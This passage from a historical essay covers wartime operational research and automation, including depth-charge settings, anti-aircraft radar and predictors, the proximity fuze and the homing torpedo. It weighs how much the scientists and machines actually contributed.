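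Several other things improved at about the same time. More radars arrived, some able to measure height, and crews gained experience. Pile and Douglas regrouped the searchlights in clusters of three to give a stronger light. Pile reported in The London Gazette that new, more powerful heavy guns came into service from 1942, along with a steady supply of new radar. Nobody kept a set of comparable batteries without scientists, so the records cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the scientists.

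Rounds per aircraft also measured only part of the guns' purpose. Douglas argued that their value lay mainly in turning some bombers back and keeping the others too high for careful bombing. On the night of the great raid on Coventry in November 1940, the guns brought down one bomber, or possibly two. About 60 of some 500 crews sent to bomb the city failed to do so, and the official historian thought that the defences might have deterred a substantial number of them. A battery could have improved its ratio by firing only at easy targets, but this would have made the city less safe. The ratio was useful for comparing methods of aiming at similar targets but was a poor guide to whether a battery should fire at all.

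### The depth-charge study

Coastal Command gave Blackett a problem with better data. Its aircraft attacked German submarines (U-boats) with depth charges, underwater bombs that were usually set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. In 1941 E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the results of attacks up to that August. In his figures, as the Air Ministry later published them, only about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, about 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one and another 15 per cent had done some damage.

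The deep setting rested on a sensible argument that a U-boat's crew would often see the aircraft first and dive, so the boat would be well below the surface by the time the depth charges fell. The section's own figures supported the first part of this argument, since the crews of at least 60 per cent of the U-boats that aircrews sighted had seen the aircraft first.

Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than a quarter of a minute. He estimated that such a boat was about ten times as valuable a target as one that had been under for longer. A boat that has just dived is close to where it disappeared. At six knots, it covers about 150 feet in the first quarter of a minute and 600 feet in a full minute, and the aircrew cannot see which way it turns. A 250-pound depth charge was likely to sink a U-boat only within about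 15 to 20 feet.

On these figures, most of the possible success lay in the attacks for which the depth charges were set too deep. If each long-submerged boat has a value of 1 and each visible or newly submerged one a value of 10, then in 100 attacks the 60 difficult targets are worth 60 points and the 40 easier ones are worth 400, or about 87 per cent of the total. A charge that explodes at 100 feet and kills within 20 feet cannot destroy a boat less than 80 feet down, and the hull of a surfaced U-boat reached down only about 15 feet. The same charge set to 25 feet would reach it.

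The officers had been planning for the typical U-boat, which had time to dive. The analysis led them to focus on the minority they had a real chance of sinking. Coastal Command's staff already knew, however, that surfaced boats were the most important targets, and a paper of December 1939 had made the same point. Williams added an estimate of how much the deep setting reduced the effectiveness of their attacks.

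The change also depended on equipment. The depth charges of 1941 could not explode at less than 100 feet, and a device that worked at 25 feet appeared only in July 1942. The section also asked for a stronger explosive. The chance of catching part of a U-boat rises with the cube of the lethal radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would make a charge about 75 per cent more effective. The Admiralty controlled the supply and gave priority to other weapons, so the better explosive arrived only in April 1942.

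By the end of the war, aircraft had sunk as many U-boats as ships had. As with the guns, several improvements overlapped, including better radar, searchlights carried by aircraft, and white paint that made the aircraft harder to see. The case for the shallow setting is still stronger than the case for the gunnery figures, because it does not depend only on before-and-after comparisons. It also rests on an argument from the U-boat's position and the charge's lethal radius, which anyone can follow.

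People chose the new depth setting in advance, as they would a barrage plan, so the decision was not delegated to a machine. Different people now chose the depth, using different evidence.

Coastal Command's analysts also found a way round a fault that had spoiled rounds per aircraft, which mixed up the skill of the crews with the supply of targets. They wrote the number of sightings as

sightings = distance flown × *S* × *D*,

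where *D* is the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile and *S*, measured in miles, is the effective width of the strip that an aircraft searches. Suppose patrols fly 120,000 miles over an area with one surfaced U-boat per 50,000 square miles, and make 24 sightings. *S* is then 10 miles. If sightings halve the next month because half the U-boats have left, *S* is still 10 miles, and nobody needs to blame the crews. The method requires an estimate of *D* from some other source. In the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic, the Admiralty could sometimes supply one that was accurate to about 20 per cent.

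### Advising and deciding

Blackett (1941), in *Scientists at the Operational Level*, told senior Admiralty staff that scientists could encourage numerical thinking and help "avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". He wanted analysts to work inside a commander's headquarters, where they could see the problems and the records, and to leave decisions to the commander. The talk led to his appointment as the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research that December. His group there found that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones. This is partly because doubling the number of ships doubles the area they cover but lengthens the perimeter that escorts must guard by only about 41 per cent.

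The formal division of work seems to have held, since the Air Ministry's history records that scientists rarely, if ever, did more than advise. The head of a section could, however, go directly to the commander-in-chief. The arrangement worked less well when the scientists were not close at hand. When Fighter Command's section moved away from headquarters for a short time in 1943, the standard of its work soon fell. Coastal Command decided at a meeting with no analyst present to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the depth charge, and the Air Ministry's historian judged that this was almost certainly a mistake.

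Scientists' advice could still strongly influence arguments between commanders. Coastal Command wanted to attack U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay, while powerful opponents thought the aircraft would do more good bombing Germany. Williams's calculations supported the patrols, which gave the command an obvious reason to welcome them. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who led the RAF's target-marking Pathfinder Force, complained that scientists had "preconceived ideas" and then set out to prove them. Scientists did make mistakes. Coastal Command's operational research section promoted a low-level bombsight that failed and was pessimistic about the one that eventually succeeded. Even then, crews who judged the moment of release by eye sank more U-boats than crews who used a sight.

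Claims about the overall effect of operational research vary widely. The physicist J. D. Bernal, a wartime scientific adviser, wrote that Germany's failure to use it contributed to its defeat. In *Rational Action* (2015), the historian William Thomas argues that officers were already examining and revising their own methods, and that scientists joined and strengthened this work. He is sceptical of the familiar story in which scientists brought reason to officers bound by tradition.

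Most of the British evidence fits Thomas's account better. Gunners improvised plotting drills while the scientists were developing theirs, and Coastal Command's staff knew that surfaced U-boats were the targets that mattered. The change in the aircraft's paint also began within the service. In spring 1941, before Coastal Command had a research section, one of its groups asked permission to paint the black undersides of its bombers light blue. The scientists encouraged the trials and explained why pale paint helped. Light reflected from the sea was only about a twentieth as bright as the sky, so even a white aircraft would look dark from below, and a black one darker still. By the end of the year the undersides were white.

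## The SCR-584 radar and the M-9 director, 1940–1944

By 1941 British gunners could aim at an aircraft they could not see, but people still had to follow its radar echo by hand, and good predictors were hard to build. Two laboratories in the United States worked on these problems separately. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built an electrical predictor that the army adopted as the M-9 director. The Radiation Laboratory, a new radar research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built the SCR-584, a radar that could keep itself pointed at an aircraft.

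### Voltages in place of cams

In the spring of 1940 the Bell physicist D. B. Parkinson was working on an instrument in which a potentiometer controlled a pen that moved across a strip of paper. A potentiometer is a coil of resistance wire with a sliding contact whose voltage depends on its position. One night Parkinson dreamed that he was with a gun crew whose every shot brought down an aircraft, and that his potentiometer was mounted on the gun. He had no experience of fire control, but around 1 June he proposed an electrical predictor to his superior, Clarence Lovell.

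Their machine, called the T-10 until the army adopted it, used the same flat-map method as Sperry's mechanical predictors. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who oversaw the project for the government, wrote that a close electrical copy of a mechanical predictor would give the clearest comparison between the two technologies.

The T-10 represented distances as voltages, whereas a Sperry predictor used the position of a slide or the angle of a shaft. Amplifiers added the voltages. To multiply a distance by a sine, the engineers wound the potentiometer's wire on a card shaped so that the output followed a sine curve. Other shaped cards held the firing tables, which Sperry had cut into metal cams.

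Lovell's main innovation was to make servomechanisms solve equations. Sperry's motors had only passed values from one stage of the calculation to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that one volt stands for 100 yards and the shell should meet the aircraft 3,000 yards east and 4,000 yards north of the gun. The machine holds these distances as 30 and 40 volts. The gun's azimuth, *A*, is the angle at which

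30 × cos *A* − 40 × sin *A* = 0.

A motor turns a shaft carrying potentiometers, which multiply one of the two voltages by the cosine of the shaft's angle and the other by the sine. An amplifier drives the motor with the difference between the two products. At 30 degrees the difference is about +6 volts, so the motor turns the shaft further. At 40 degrees it is about −2.7 volts, so the motor turns the shaft back. The shaft settles at the correct angle, 36.9 degrees, where the difference is zero.

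The T-10 had four of these motors and 30 amplifiers, and it weighed 1,600 pounds, nearly twice as much as Sperry's M-7. Its voltages could also drift. According to *Pre-Nike (Anti Aircraft Guns)*, an enthusiast's web page that includes veterans' recollections, crews had to reset the amplifiers to zero by hand every few minutes. On the scale in the example, a drift of half a volt would shift the aircraft's computed position by 50 yards.

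### A radar beam that circled its target

The US Army's first gun-laying radar, the SCR-268, used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and its readings were too rough for accurate fire. A shorter wavelength gives a narrower beam from an aerial of the same size, but American valves could not generate short waves with enough power. In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to the United States, which produced ten kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the civilian body that paid for much American weapons research, set up the Radiation Laboratory to develop it. One of the laboratory's first three projects was a radar to track aircraft automatically for 90 mm guns.

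Even at a wavelength of ten centimetres, the beam was much wider than an aircraft. *Pre-Nike* gives a width of 4 degrees for the finished SCR-584, which is about 700 yards at a range of 10,000 yards. An echo alone would show only that the aircraft was somewhere in the beam.

To locate an aircraft more precisely, the SCR-584 tilted its beam slightly away from the aerial's centre line and spun it 30 times a second, so that it traced a narrow cone. When the aircraft was on the centre line, the beam stayed the same distance from it all the way round and the echo was steady. When the aircraft was above the line, the echo strengthened as the beam swung up and weakened as it swung down. The size of this fluctuation showed how far the aerial was off target, and its timing showed in which direction. Circuits converted the fluctuation into error signals for azimuth and elevation, and motors moved the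 aerial until the errors disappeared.

The radar sent out 1,707 pulses a second, so it sampled the echo about 57 times in each turn of the beam. The resulting error in direction was about 0.06 degrees, or about a seventieth of the beam's width. At a range of 10,000 yards, this was an error of about 10 yards.

Mechanical predictors were already choosing the aiming point before the M-9, so the M-9 on its own involved little new delegation. The SCR-584 took over tracking, a task of perception. Once it had locked on, nobody had to judge the aircraft's direction from moment to moment.

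The SCR-584's readings jittered even when it was tracking well, because the strongest reflection jumped from one part of an aircraft to another. When the radar fed the M-9, the director's predictions magnified these errors, as happened with unsteady tracking by eye. With readings one second apart, a 10-yard error in one of them would move the burst by 110 yards if the shell's flight took 11 seconds. Averaging over a longer time helped, as plotting had helped British gunners, but it made the predictions lag when the pilot turned. Weaver compared this to a problem in telephone engineering, with the aircraft's true motion as the signal and the tracking errors as noise.

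The two laboratories exchanged visits while they worked. Before he settled the design of his tracking unit, Ivan Getting, a young physicist who became one of the leaders of the radar project, wanted to know how quickly the T-10 could respond to changing data. But no one was formally in charge of making the two machines work together.

### Measuring error instead of counting hits

The NDRC needed a way to tell how well the T-10 worked. The usual test was to fire at a cloth sleeve towed behind an aircraft while cameras recorded the bursts. Results varied from one operator to another, and from day to day with the same operator, so a good score could mean a good predictor, a skilled crew or luck.

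In August 1941 Weaver's section hired Barber Coleman, an Illinois firm that made machine tools and textile machinery, to build the Dynamic Tester. Three metal cams represented an imaginary aircraft's azimuth, elevation and range, and motors turned the predictor's handwheels as a perfect operator would. Three more cams supplied the correct firing solution. The tester compared this with the predictor's output and drew the error on a chart. Samuel Caldwell, a member of the section, recalled that lucky hits did not count. Engineers could change the cams to simulate level flight, dive bombing or a close attack, and a switch added jitter to the data.

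Unlike the figure for rounds per aircraft, the tester measured the predictor alone, and it could give two predictors exactly the same flight. But it tested them only on courses that engineers had thought of and cut into cams. It could not show how often a German pilot would fly those courses, and its designers did not intend it to replace live firing.

The SCR-584 was also useful for testing. When engineers used it to track shells from 90 mm guns at Fort Monroe, Virginia, they found a significant error in the army's firing tables. The tables came from a differential analyzer, a large mechanical calculator, and its operator had set up the gears incorrectly. Sperry had already built the error into the cams of its M-7 predictors, while Bell could still correct its own machine. Comparing an M-7 with the printed tables would not have revealed the error, because both contained it.

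### Buying before testing

The army did not wait for any of these measurements. In October 1941 Weaver reported that the army's Ordnance Department would feel obliged to buy the T-10 even if it was worse than Sperry's M-4, provided there was a good supply. In November the army announced an order for 200. The first prototype left for Fort Monroe on 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

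In the tests that followed, the T-10 did about as well as Sperry's predictors, or slightly worse. The army's antiaircraft board judged them about equal. Weaver's section recommended building a small batch for field trials before full production, but the army adopted the T-10 as the M-9 in mid-February 1942.

One of its reasons was that Sperry's factories were overstretched, while Western Electric, the telephone company's manufacturing arm, had spare capacity. The other was that an electrical predictor had no cams to machine, so less skilled workers could assemble much of it from existing parts. This advantage was smaller than it first looked, because the shaped potentiometers needed wire of very even resistance and new machines to wind it.

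The critics thought the army was buying a design with an obvious flaw. George Stibitz, a Bell mathematician who had joined Weaver's section, argued that the T-10's poor handling of jittery data did far more harm than any inaccuracy in its parts. He wanted the fault fixed before the army spent at least $2.5 million on the first few machines. Duncan Stewart, another member of the section, predicted "prohibitive" trouble in the field. Stewart was also the president of Barber Coleman, and the army had earlier turned down a predictor of his own.

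The army had the stronger case. It had too few predictors in early 1942 and badly needed a second source, even if the new ones were only about as good as Sperry's. The critics also got most of what they wanted, because Weaver's section extended Bell's contract to pay for better smoothing. Bell finished this work in the spring of 1942, months before the first M-9s left the factory in October, so ordering early saved time without fixing every detail of the design. Western Electric eventually built more than 1,500 M-9s and related models.

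However, the order committed the army to the T-10's basic method. In February 1941 Weaver's section had suggested a more fundamental redesign, which became Bell's T-15. This machine stored one early position of the aircraft, subtracted it from the current position and divided by the time between them. A 10-yard error moves the burst by 110 yards when the readings are one second apart, but by only 11 yards when they are ten seconds apart. The T-15 also worked with the relatively small difference between the present and future positions, so its components did not have to be as accurate.

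Bell completed the T-15's design in November 1941, the same month as the order for 200 T-10s, and had a working machine about a year later. In tests it was about twice as accurate as the T-10 and reached a solution two to three times as fast. It performed about as well as a rival method Wiener had devised. The army never adopted it, because the M-9 was already in production.

It is uncertain how much accuracy the army lost by keeping the M-9 instead of adopting the T-15. When shells scatter much more widely than the distance at which a burst can do damage, halving the error in both azimuth and elevation puts up to four times as many of them close enough. The real gain would have been smaller, since the T-15 could not correct errors in tracking, fuzes or the guns themselves. The T-10 went from prototype to production in about ten months. At the same pace, the first T-15s would have appeared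 in the autumn of 1943, several months before the M-9 and SCR-584 proved themselves together in combat. This was harder to see in late 1942, when changing models would have disrupted a production line that had only just started. The army's reasons for accepting a mediocre machine in a shortage weakened once it had a steady supply, but by then it also had a factory, trained crews and spare parts for the M-9.

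### Four years from idea to combat

| Date | Predictor | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1940 | Parkinson has the idea | |
| November 1940 | NDRC gives Bell a contract | Getting joins the tracking project |
| May 1941 | | Engineers test the spinning beam on a roof at MIT |
| November 1941 | Army orders 200 | |
| December 1941 | Prototype leaves for Fort Monroe | |
| February 1942 | Army adopts the M-9 | Prototype passes army tests |
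| April 1942 | | Army adopts the SCR-584 |
| October 1942 | First M-9s leave the factory | |
| Mid-1943 | | Full production begins |
| Early 1944 | Used with the radar at Anzio | Used with the predictor at Anzio |

Bell went from a proposal to factory production in 28 months, in a field that was new to it. This was rapid by peacetime standards. Sperry had spent about five years getting from the army's first experiments to the T-6, of which it then sold twelve.

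The SCR-584 and the M-9 did not prove themselves together until Anzio, almost three years after the main German night raids on London had ended and more than two years after the United States entered the war. The army's decisions caused little of this delay. It adopted the M-9 about ten weeks after the prototype was shipped, and the SCR-584 about two months after its tests. In the autumn of 1942, the army compared the SCR-584 prototype with one radar from Bell and one from Canada, connecting each in turn to a T-10 director and a power-driven 90 mm gun. The SCR-584 performed best at blind firing, and Bell's radar went into only limited production.

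Manufacturing took much longer. Each SCR-584 weighed ten tons, contained 140 valves and cost about $100,000. Its specification also kept changing. The army revised its requirements in December 1942, and in August 1943 a Signal Corps laboratory was about to start repackaging the set, according to a progress report reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943). The emergency sped up the army's decisions much more than it sped up the delivery of working equipment to the field.

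### Anzio and the German response

Allied troops landed at Anzio, on the Italian coast south of Rome, on 22 January 1944. German airfields were close by, and the port and its shipping made a small, crowded target. By March the Allied anti-aircraft defenses had two SCR-584s and sixteen of the new directors. Anzio was the first clear success for the radar and director together, though some battalions may have used the pair earlier in the Mediterranean.

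*5th Army Antiaircraft, Salerno to Florence* is Fifth Army's short history, written for its own gunners in 1944. It counts 204 aircraft destroyed in 291 attacks over the whole defence of the beachhead. About three-quarters of the attacks came at night. The history credits "new techniques" with making fire at unseen targets "deadly accurate", in contrast to the barrages German aircrews had met before. It doesn't name the equipment, which was probably still secret.

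The history gives 68 aircraft destroyed by 22 February and then mentions 178 raids. If all those raids fell in the same period, the guns destroyed about 0.4 aircraft per raid in the first month and about 1.2 afterwards. That improvement is consistent with the arrival of better radar and predictors, but it is weak evidence that they caused it. The totals combine heavy and light guns, day and night, and raids of different sizes, and two radars could not have directed every heavy battery on the beachhead. The figures also come from the gunners themselves, although they include only aircraft that someone saw crash.

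The Germans tried to counter the heavy anti-aircraft guns by shelling them during air raids, and American field artillery shelled the German guns in return. At night, German aircraft began flying low over the front line, where the heavy guns could not fire without endangering Allied troops. Barrages from hundreds of light guns, the old method that radar and predictors were supposed to replace, were the best available defence in that part of the beachhead, and they drove the aircraft away.

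Pilots could also throw off the M-9's aim more simply, by changing course or height. Its calculations were still based on an aircraft flying straight and level, and bomber crews quickly learned not to do that under fire. Bell and MIT were studying how to predict curved flight, but the army had rushed the M-9 into production before their work produced usable results. The flying bombs that Germany launched at London from June 1944 suited the M-9 much better, since they had no pilot to take evasive action.

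### What the crews still had to do

The combination still depended on people. Someone had to choose which echo to follow, and the SCR-584 could not search for other aircraft while tracking one. Operators matched a marker on a screen to the aircraft's echo. Officers decided when to open fire, and gunners loaded the shells. With time fuzes, somebody also had to get each shell from the fuze-setter into the gun on schedule. According to *Pre-Nike*, up to seven seconds could pass between setting a fuze and firing, so engineers modified the computers to give the setting that would be right when the gun fired.

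The radar crew worked in a dark, air-conditioned trailer. Operators of the older SCR-268 had sat in the open on the rotating aerial mount, where sunlight washed out their screens and cold made their hands clumsy. The trailer made the displays easier to read, but it separated the radar operators from the people at the telescopes outside.

In July and August 1944 four army officers and two Bell employees, one of them Lovell, toured antiaircraft batteries in Europe and watched them in action. They found that crews had to concentrate unreasonably hard to use the equipment. The M-9 could take its data from the radar, from the telescopes and range finder, or from a mixture, and the group thought it had "too many sources of present position data". Crews had to judge which source to trust and switch between them during an engagement.

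Operators could not always rely on the radar. Echoes from the ground could hide a low aircraft, two aircraft flying close together could look like one, and the enemy might jam the signal. In those cases people had to track by eye. The group recommended putting the telescopes at the radar station, so that an operator could switch methods without changing seats or learning different controls. It also criticised the SCR-584 for being unable to search and track at once, which Bell's own radar could do.

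In a letter to the navy in April 1945, Getting argued that people should do less because operators guessed wrongly, reacted slowly, succumbed to "battle fever" and could not make full use of radar data. He was seeking priority for his own automatic system, so he had as much of an interest in this conclusion as Bell had in criticising a competitor's radar.

The Bell group's explanation fits the evidence from the batteries better. Much of the strain came from coordinating a radar and a predictor that two laboratories had designed separately and whose operators worked in different places. More automation could have removed some of that work, but it would not have helped when the radar lost a low aircraft among the ground echoes and the crew needed a quick way to take over.

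## The proximity fuze and the homing torpedo

The SCR-584 and the M-9 improved the aim of heavy guns, but the shells still needed a fuze to burst them at the right moment. American warships had the same problem. The clockwork time fuze in their 5-inch shells was accurate to within a few hundredths of a second, so most of the error came from measuring the range, setting the fuze and loading the shell.

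Judging by the flight times in the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945), a timing error of a tenth of a second would misplace a 5-inch shell's burst by about 124 feet at ranges of 4,200 to 7,500 yards. The navy's proximity fuzes went off within 60 to 100 feet of an aircraft, depending on the model, which gives an idea of how close a burst had to be.

### How a shell sensed an aircraft

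A proximity fuze sent out a continuous radio wave as its shell flew. When the shell neared an aircraft, some of the wave bounced back and combined with the outgoing wave. The two waves reinforced each other at some distances and partly cancelled at others, so the combined signal rose and fell as the shell moved.

Each time the shell comes half a wavelength closer, the echo's round trip shortens by a whole wavelength, and the signal goes through one full rise and fall. If *v* is the speed at which the shell and the aircraft approach each other and *λ* is the wavelength, the frequency of the ripple is

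*f* = 2*v* ÷ *λ*.

*Microwave Radar At War (2)* (Goebel, 2024) gives wavelengths of 1.36 to 1.67 metres for the fuze. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres and an approach speed of 500 metres a second, the signal ripples about 670 times a second.

An amplifier strengthened the ripple and fed it to a thyratron, a gas-filled valve that worked as a switch. As the shell neared its target, the echo grew stronger, and so did the ripple. When the ripple reached a certain strength, the thyratron released a stored electrical charge into a small detonator, which set off the shell.

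With the proximity fuze, nobody had to work out the moment of the burst in advance, so errors in setting the fuze and in allowing for loading time disappeared. The shell still had to pass within about 70 feet of the aircraft, and the director still needed the time of flight to calculate the lead.

The proximity fuze automated one decision, when the shell should explode, using a crude test. Anything nearby that reflected radio waves strongly enough would trigger it, including a friendly aircraft. The sea could set off early models, and Goebel notes that heavy cloud sometimes did too. Engineers kept the fuze inert for the first few hundred yards to protect the ship that fired the shell, and they made a later model that worked close to the sea. But they had no way to make the fuze distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft.

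### Building a radio that could survive a gun

Before the war, British researchers started with fuzes that responded to light or sound. In the autumn of 1939 W. A. S. Butement, an engineer working on army radar, suggested two ways to use radio. A signal from the ground could trigger the shell, or the shell could carry its own sensor. The second idea soon looked more practical and led to a circuit design, but Butement had no time to develop it.

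In August 1940 the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance asked the NDRC for a proximity fuze. The committee gave the job to a new group under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and named the group Section T, for Tuve. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which grew out of the section, dates his appointment to 24 August. The British mission that brought the cavity magnetron to the United States in September also brought Butement's circuit. According to Goebel, Section T had a laboratory version working within days.

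Turning the circuit into a fuze was much harder. Firing a 5-inch gun accelerated the shell at 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity, so a part weighing one gram pressed on its mounting as if it weighed 20 kilograms. The shell then spun at nearly 500 turns a second. The circuit depended on glass valves, and the whole fuze had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle.

NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, credits the physicist James Van Allen with starting the search for valves tough enough to survive being fired from a gun. Engineers began with miniature valves, including some made for hearing aids. They spun the valves in centrifuges, dropped them on concrete and fired them from guns, then strengthened the parts that broke. They fired shells straight up so they could recover the pieces and see what had failed.

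The battery was another problem, because ordinary dry batteries lasted as little as three months in the South Pacific. The replacement kept its liquid in a glass capsule. The shock of firing broke the glass, and the shell's spin forced the liquid between the battery's plates. It lasted almost indefinitely in storage, and it made the fuze safer to handle because it supplied no power until the gun fired.

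On 29 January 1942 the navy fired a batch of proximity fuzes from a pilot assembly line, and 52 per cent worked at the end of a five-mile flight over water. It ordered pilot production at once. It required only half the fuzes to work, a very low standard for ammunition, and committed more than $50 million before testing any against a real aircraft. The gamble was reasonable because time fuzes nearly always went off, but often in the wrong place, so a proximity fuze that failed half the time could still bring down more aircraft.

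Firing a fuze destroyed it, so the navy could test only samples. Every day it flew some from the ammunition depot in California to a proving ground in Virginia, 3,000 miles away. If 35 fuzes in a sample of 50 work, the true success rate for the whole batch probably lies between about 57 and 83 per cent, which is precise enough to catch a bad batch. Section T also inspected the factories and, according to Defense Media Network, shut several down because their components were poor.

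In August 1942 the cruiser *Cleveland* tested the fuze against three radio-controlled aircraft in Chesapeake Bay. Howeth, who was on board, wrote in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that four bursts destroyed all three early on the first day of a two-day trial. The fuze had its first success in combat on 5 January 1943, when the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber near Guadalcanal, less than 29 months after the navy's request. Bell had needed almost as long just to get the M-9 from proposal to factory production.

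Factories delivered about 500 fuzes a day in October 1942 and more than 40,000 a day by the end of 1944, for a total of about 22 million. The price of a fuze fell from $732 to $18. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* repeats a claim that the work used about a quarter of American electronics manufacturing capacity and three-quarters of plastics-moulding capacity. Most of the workers did not know what they were making.

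### How much the fuze helped

The navy's summary lists the number of 5-inch shells fired with each kind of fuze and the number of aircraft credited to each. Its printed ratios for 1943 do not match these counts, so the ratios below are calculated from the counts.

| Year | Rounds per aircraft, time fuze | Rounds per aircraft, proximity fuze | Time-fuze figure ÷ proximity-fuze figure |
|---|---|---|---|
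| 1942 | 252 | not in combat | |
| 1943 | 592 | 150 | 4.0 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 | 2.7 |
| 1945 (to August) | 627 | 366 | 1.7 |

Of the two fuzes, the proximity fuze did better every year, but the figures for both got much worse in 1944. The U.S. Navy blamed conditions that affected every gun. Ships carried more guns, more of them fired at each target, and they opened fire at extreme range. There were more night attacks, Japanese aircraft were faster and better armoured, and crews had too little chance to train. In 1945 many of the attackers were slow, outdated aircraft with unskilled pilots, and the figures improved.

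Comparing the two fuzes within a single year avoids only some of these problems. The fast carrier groups used a high proportion of proximity fuzes. They also had the newest radar and directors, which would make the fuze look more effective than it was, and they began firing at 12,000 yards or more, which would make it look less effective. The records include half-aircraft, presumably because officers had to divide the credit when several kinds of shell might have brought down one aircraft.

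From 1943 to the end of the war, ships fired about 740 time-fuzed shells for each aircraft those shells were credited with shooting down, compared with about 340 proximity-fuzed shells, an advantage of 2.2 to 1. The navy's analysts put the advantage at about three to one. NavWeaps cites a book by Ralph Baldwin that implies six to one, and an ordnance specialist who thought four to one was more likely if half the fuzes failed.

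Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the targets. William O'Neil, chief scientist of the Center for Naval Analyses, gave NavWeaps a wartime study of carrier groups that he considered sounder than most. In that study the proximity fuze was five times as efficient as time fuzes against suicide attacks, in which the range changed too quickly for them to keep up, but less than twice as efficient against other attacks. The study covered only 65 aircraft shot down by all types of gun, and O'Neil wrote that he "would not bet the farm on any of these numbers". The evidence shows that the fuze helped a great deal, but no single ratio describes its advantage.

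### Why some gunners distrusted it

The officers and Bell employees who toured antiaircraft batteries in the summer of 1944 found that crews were often slow to recognize the fuze's value. Gunners were used to seeing the sky around an aircraft fill with bursts. With proximity fuzes, they saw few bursts near the aircraft and many far beyond it, where a self-destruct device exploded the shells that had missed.

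An example with invented numbers shows why this was misleading. A battery fires 100 shells with time fuzes, and 60 of them burst within 200 yards of the aircraft, but only one is close enough to damage it. The battery then fires 100 shells with proximity fuzes. Four pass close enough to go off and damage the aircraft, and most of the others explode far behind it. The proximity fuzes produce four times as many damaging bursts, although the sky near the aircraft looks almost empty.

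The proximity fuze made the last step of the engagement chain, judging the result, harder to do by eye. The burst from a time fuze showed roughly where the shell had gone, but a proximity-fuzed shell that missed showed only where it had self-destructed. A crew that judged its shooting by the nearest puffs of smoke would therefore conclude that the proximity fuze was worse than the time fuze, when it was better. Counting aircraft shot down over many engagements would have corrected the mistake, but a single battery might not shoot down enough to notice a difference.

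### The ban on use over land

For most of the war, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed joint British and American strategy, banned the fuze from any place where the enemy might recover an unexploded shell. Gunners could therefore use it at sea but not to bombard enemy territory. Armed guards accompanied shipments, and even the word "proximity" was secret.

The Allies feared that the enemy might copy the fuze, or might find its frequency and send out radio waves that made shells explode early. The second danger was real, since Goebel records a few cases in which radars that happened to share the fuze's frequency set fuzes off. The high failure rate made the problem worse, because if 30 per cent of the fuzes failed, 1,000 shells fired over land could leave up to 300 for the enemy to find.

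The navy therefore used the fuze mainly in the Pacific at first. Naval Gazing (2020) adds that the Allies considered Japan the least likely of their enemies to develop a countermeasure. Ships also used it to defend the beachheads at Salerno and Anzio.

The ban probably delayed the armies' use of the fuze by about a year. They saw it demonstrated in howitzer shells in September 1943 and asked for supplies late that year, but did not use it against ground troops until December 1944. A shortage of fuzes does not explain the whole delay. Factories had delivered almost two million by the end of 1943, and American ships fired only about 9,100 at aircraft that year. Ships needed large stocks, and the army's guns needed their own versions, but the ban kept the fuze off the battlefield even as production grew.

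The Chiefs made their first major exception in the summer of 1944, for the guns defending London against flying bombs, because those shells would fall in the sea or on English soil. They lifted the remaining restrictions later that year. Howeth attributes the decision to the need to defend Antwerp, while Naval Gazing and Goebel emphasise that Germany no longer had time to respond. Both explanations are plausible. In the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944, howitzer shells with proximity fuzes burst above the ground and hit soldiers sheltering in foxholes.

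It is hard to say whether the ban did more good than harm. The US Navy found after the war that German engineers had understood the principle but could not manufacture the fuze, so a captured example might not have led to a copy. Jamming the fuze would have been easier, because it required only a transmitter and the right frequency. The Allies worried enough about a German copy to build jammers against it, but never needed them.

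### A torpedo that steered towards noise

The proximity fuze controlled when a shell burst, but the gun had already set the shell's path. The Mark 24, an American homing torpedo nicknamed Fido, steered itself. Aircraft dropped it near a submarine, and it turned towards the sound of the propellers.

The homing torpedo gave aircraft a chance against U-boats that had been submerged too long for depth charges to work well. *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter by wartime US naval analysts, estimates that a minute after a U-boat dived, it could be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet. Four of the depth bombs in the chapter's example covered about 30,400 square feet. If the U-boat was equally likely to be anywhere in the larger area, even a perfectly placed attack would have only about an 11 per cent chance of sinking it. E. J. Williams had improved the odds of depth-charge attacks by concentrating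 them on U-boats that were still visible or had just dived.

The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes a torpedo with four hydrophones (underwater microphones) spaced around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked some of the sound, so the hydrophone on the side nearer the noise picked up a stronger signal.

The torpedo steered by feedback. If the right hydrophone's signal gave 6 volts and the left one's gave 4 (invented figures), the 2-volt difference drove a motor that turned the rudder to the right. A potentiometer on the rudder produced an opposing voltage that grew as the rudder turned, and the motor stopped when that voltage reached 2 volts. As the torpedo swung towards the noise, the difference between the signals shrank and the rudder straightened. The top and bottom hydrophones controlled depth in the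 same way once the sound was strong enough. Until then, the torpedo stayed at a fixed depth.

The navy raised the idea of a homing torpedo with the NDRC in late 1941. Bell and a Harvard University laboratory built separate versions but shared what they learned, and Bell alone made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942. The resulting torpedo, the Mark 24, sank its first U-boat in May 1943, about 17 months after the project began. Germany had begun work on homing torpedoes in the mid-1930s but suspended it from 1939 to 1942 because it expected a short war. Its new acoustic torpedo first hit an Allied escort ship in September 1943.

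### Keeping friendly ships out of its way

The navy had asked for a torpedo that could run at 12 knots for 5 to 15 minutes, long enough to cover one to three nautical miles. Nobody could call it back during the run. It could not distinguish an enemy propeller from a friendly one, so its users had to control what it might encounter.

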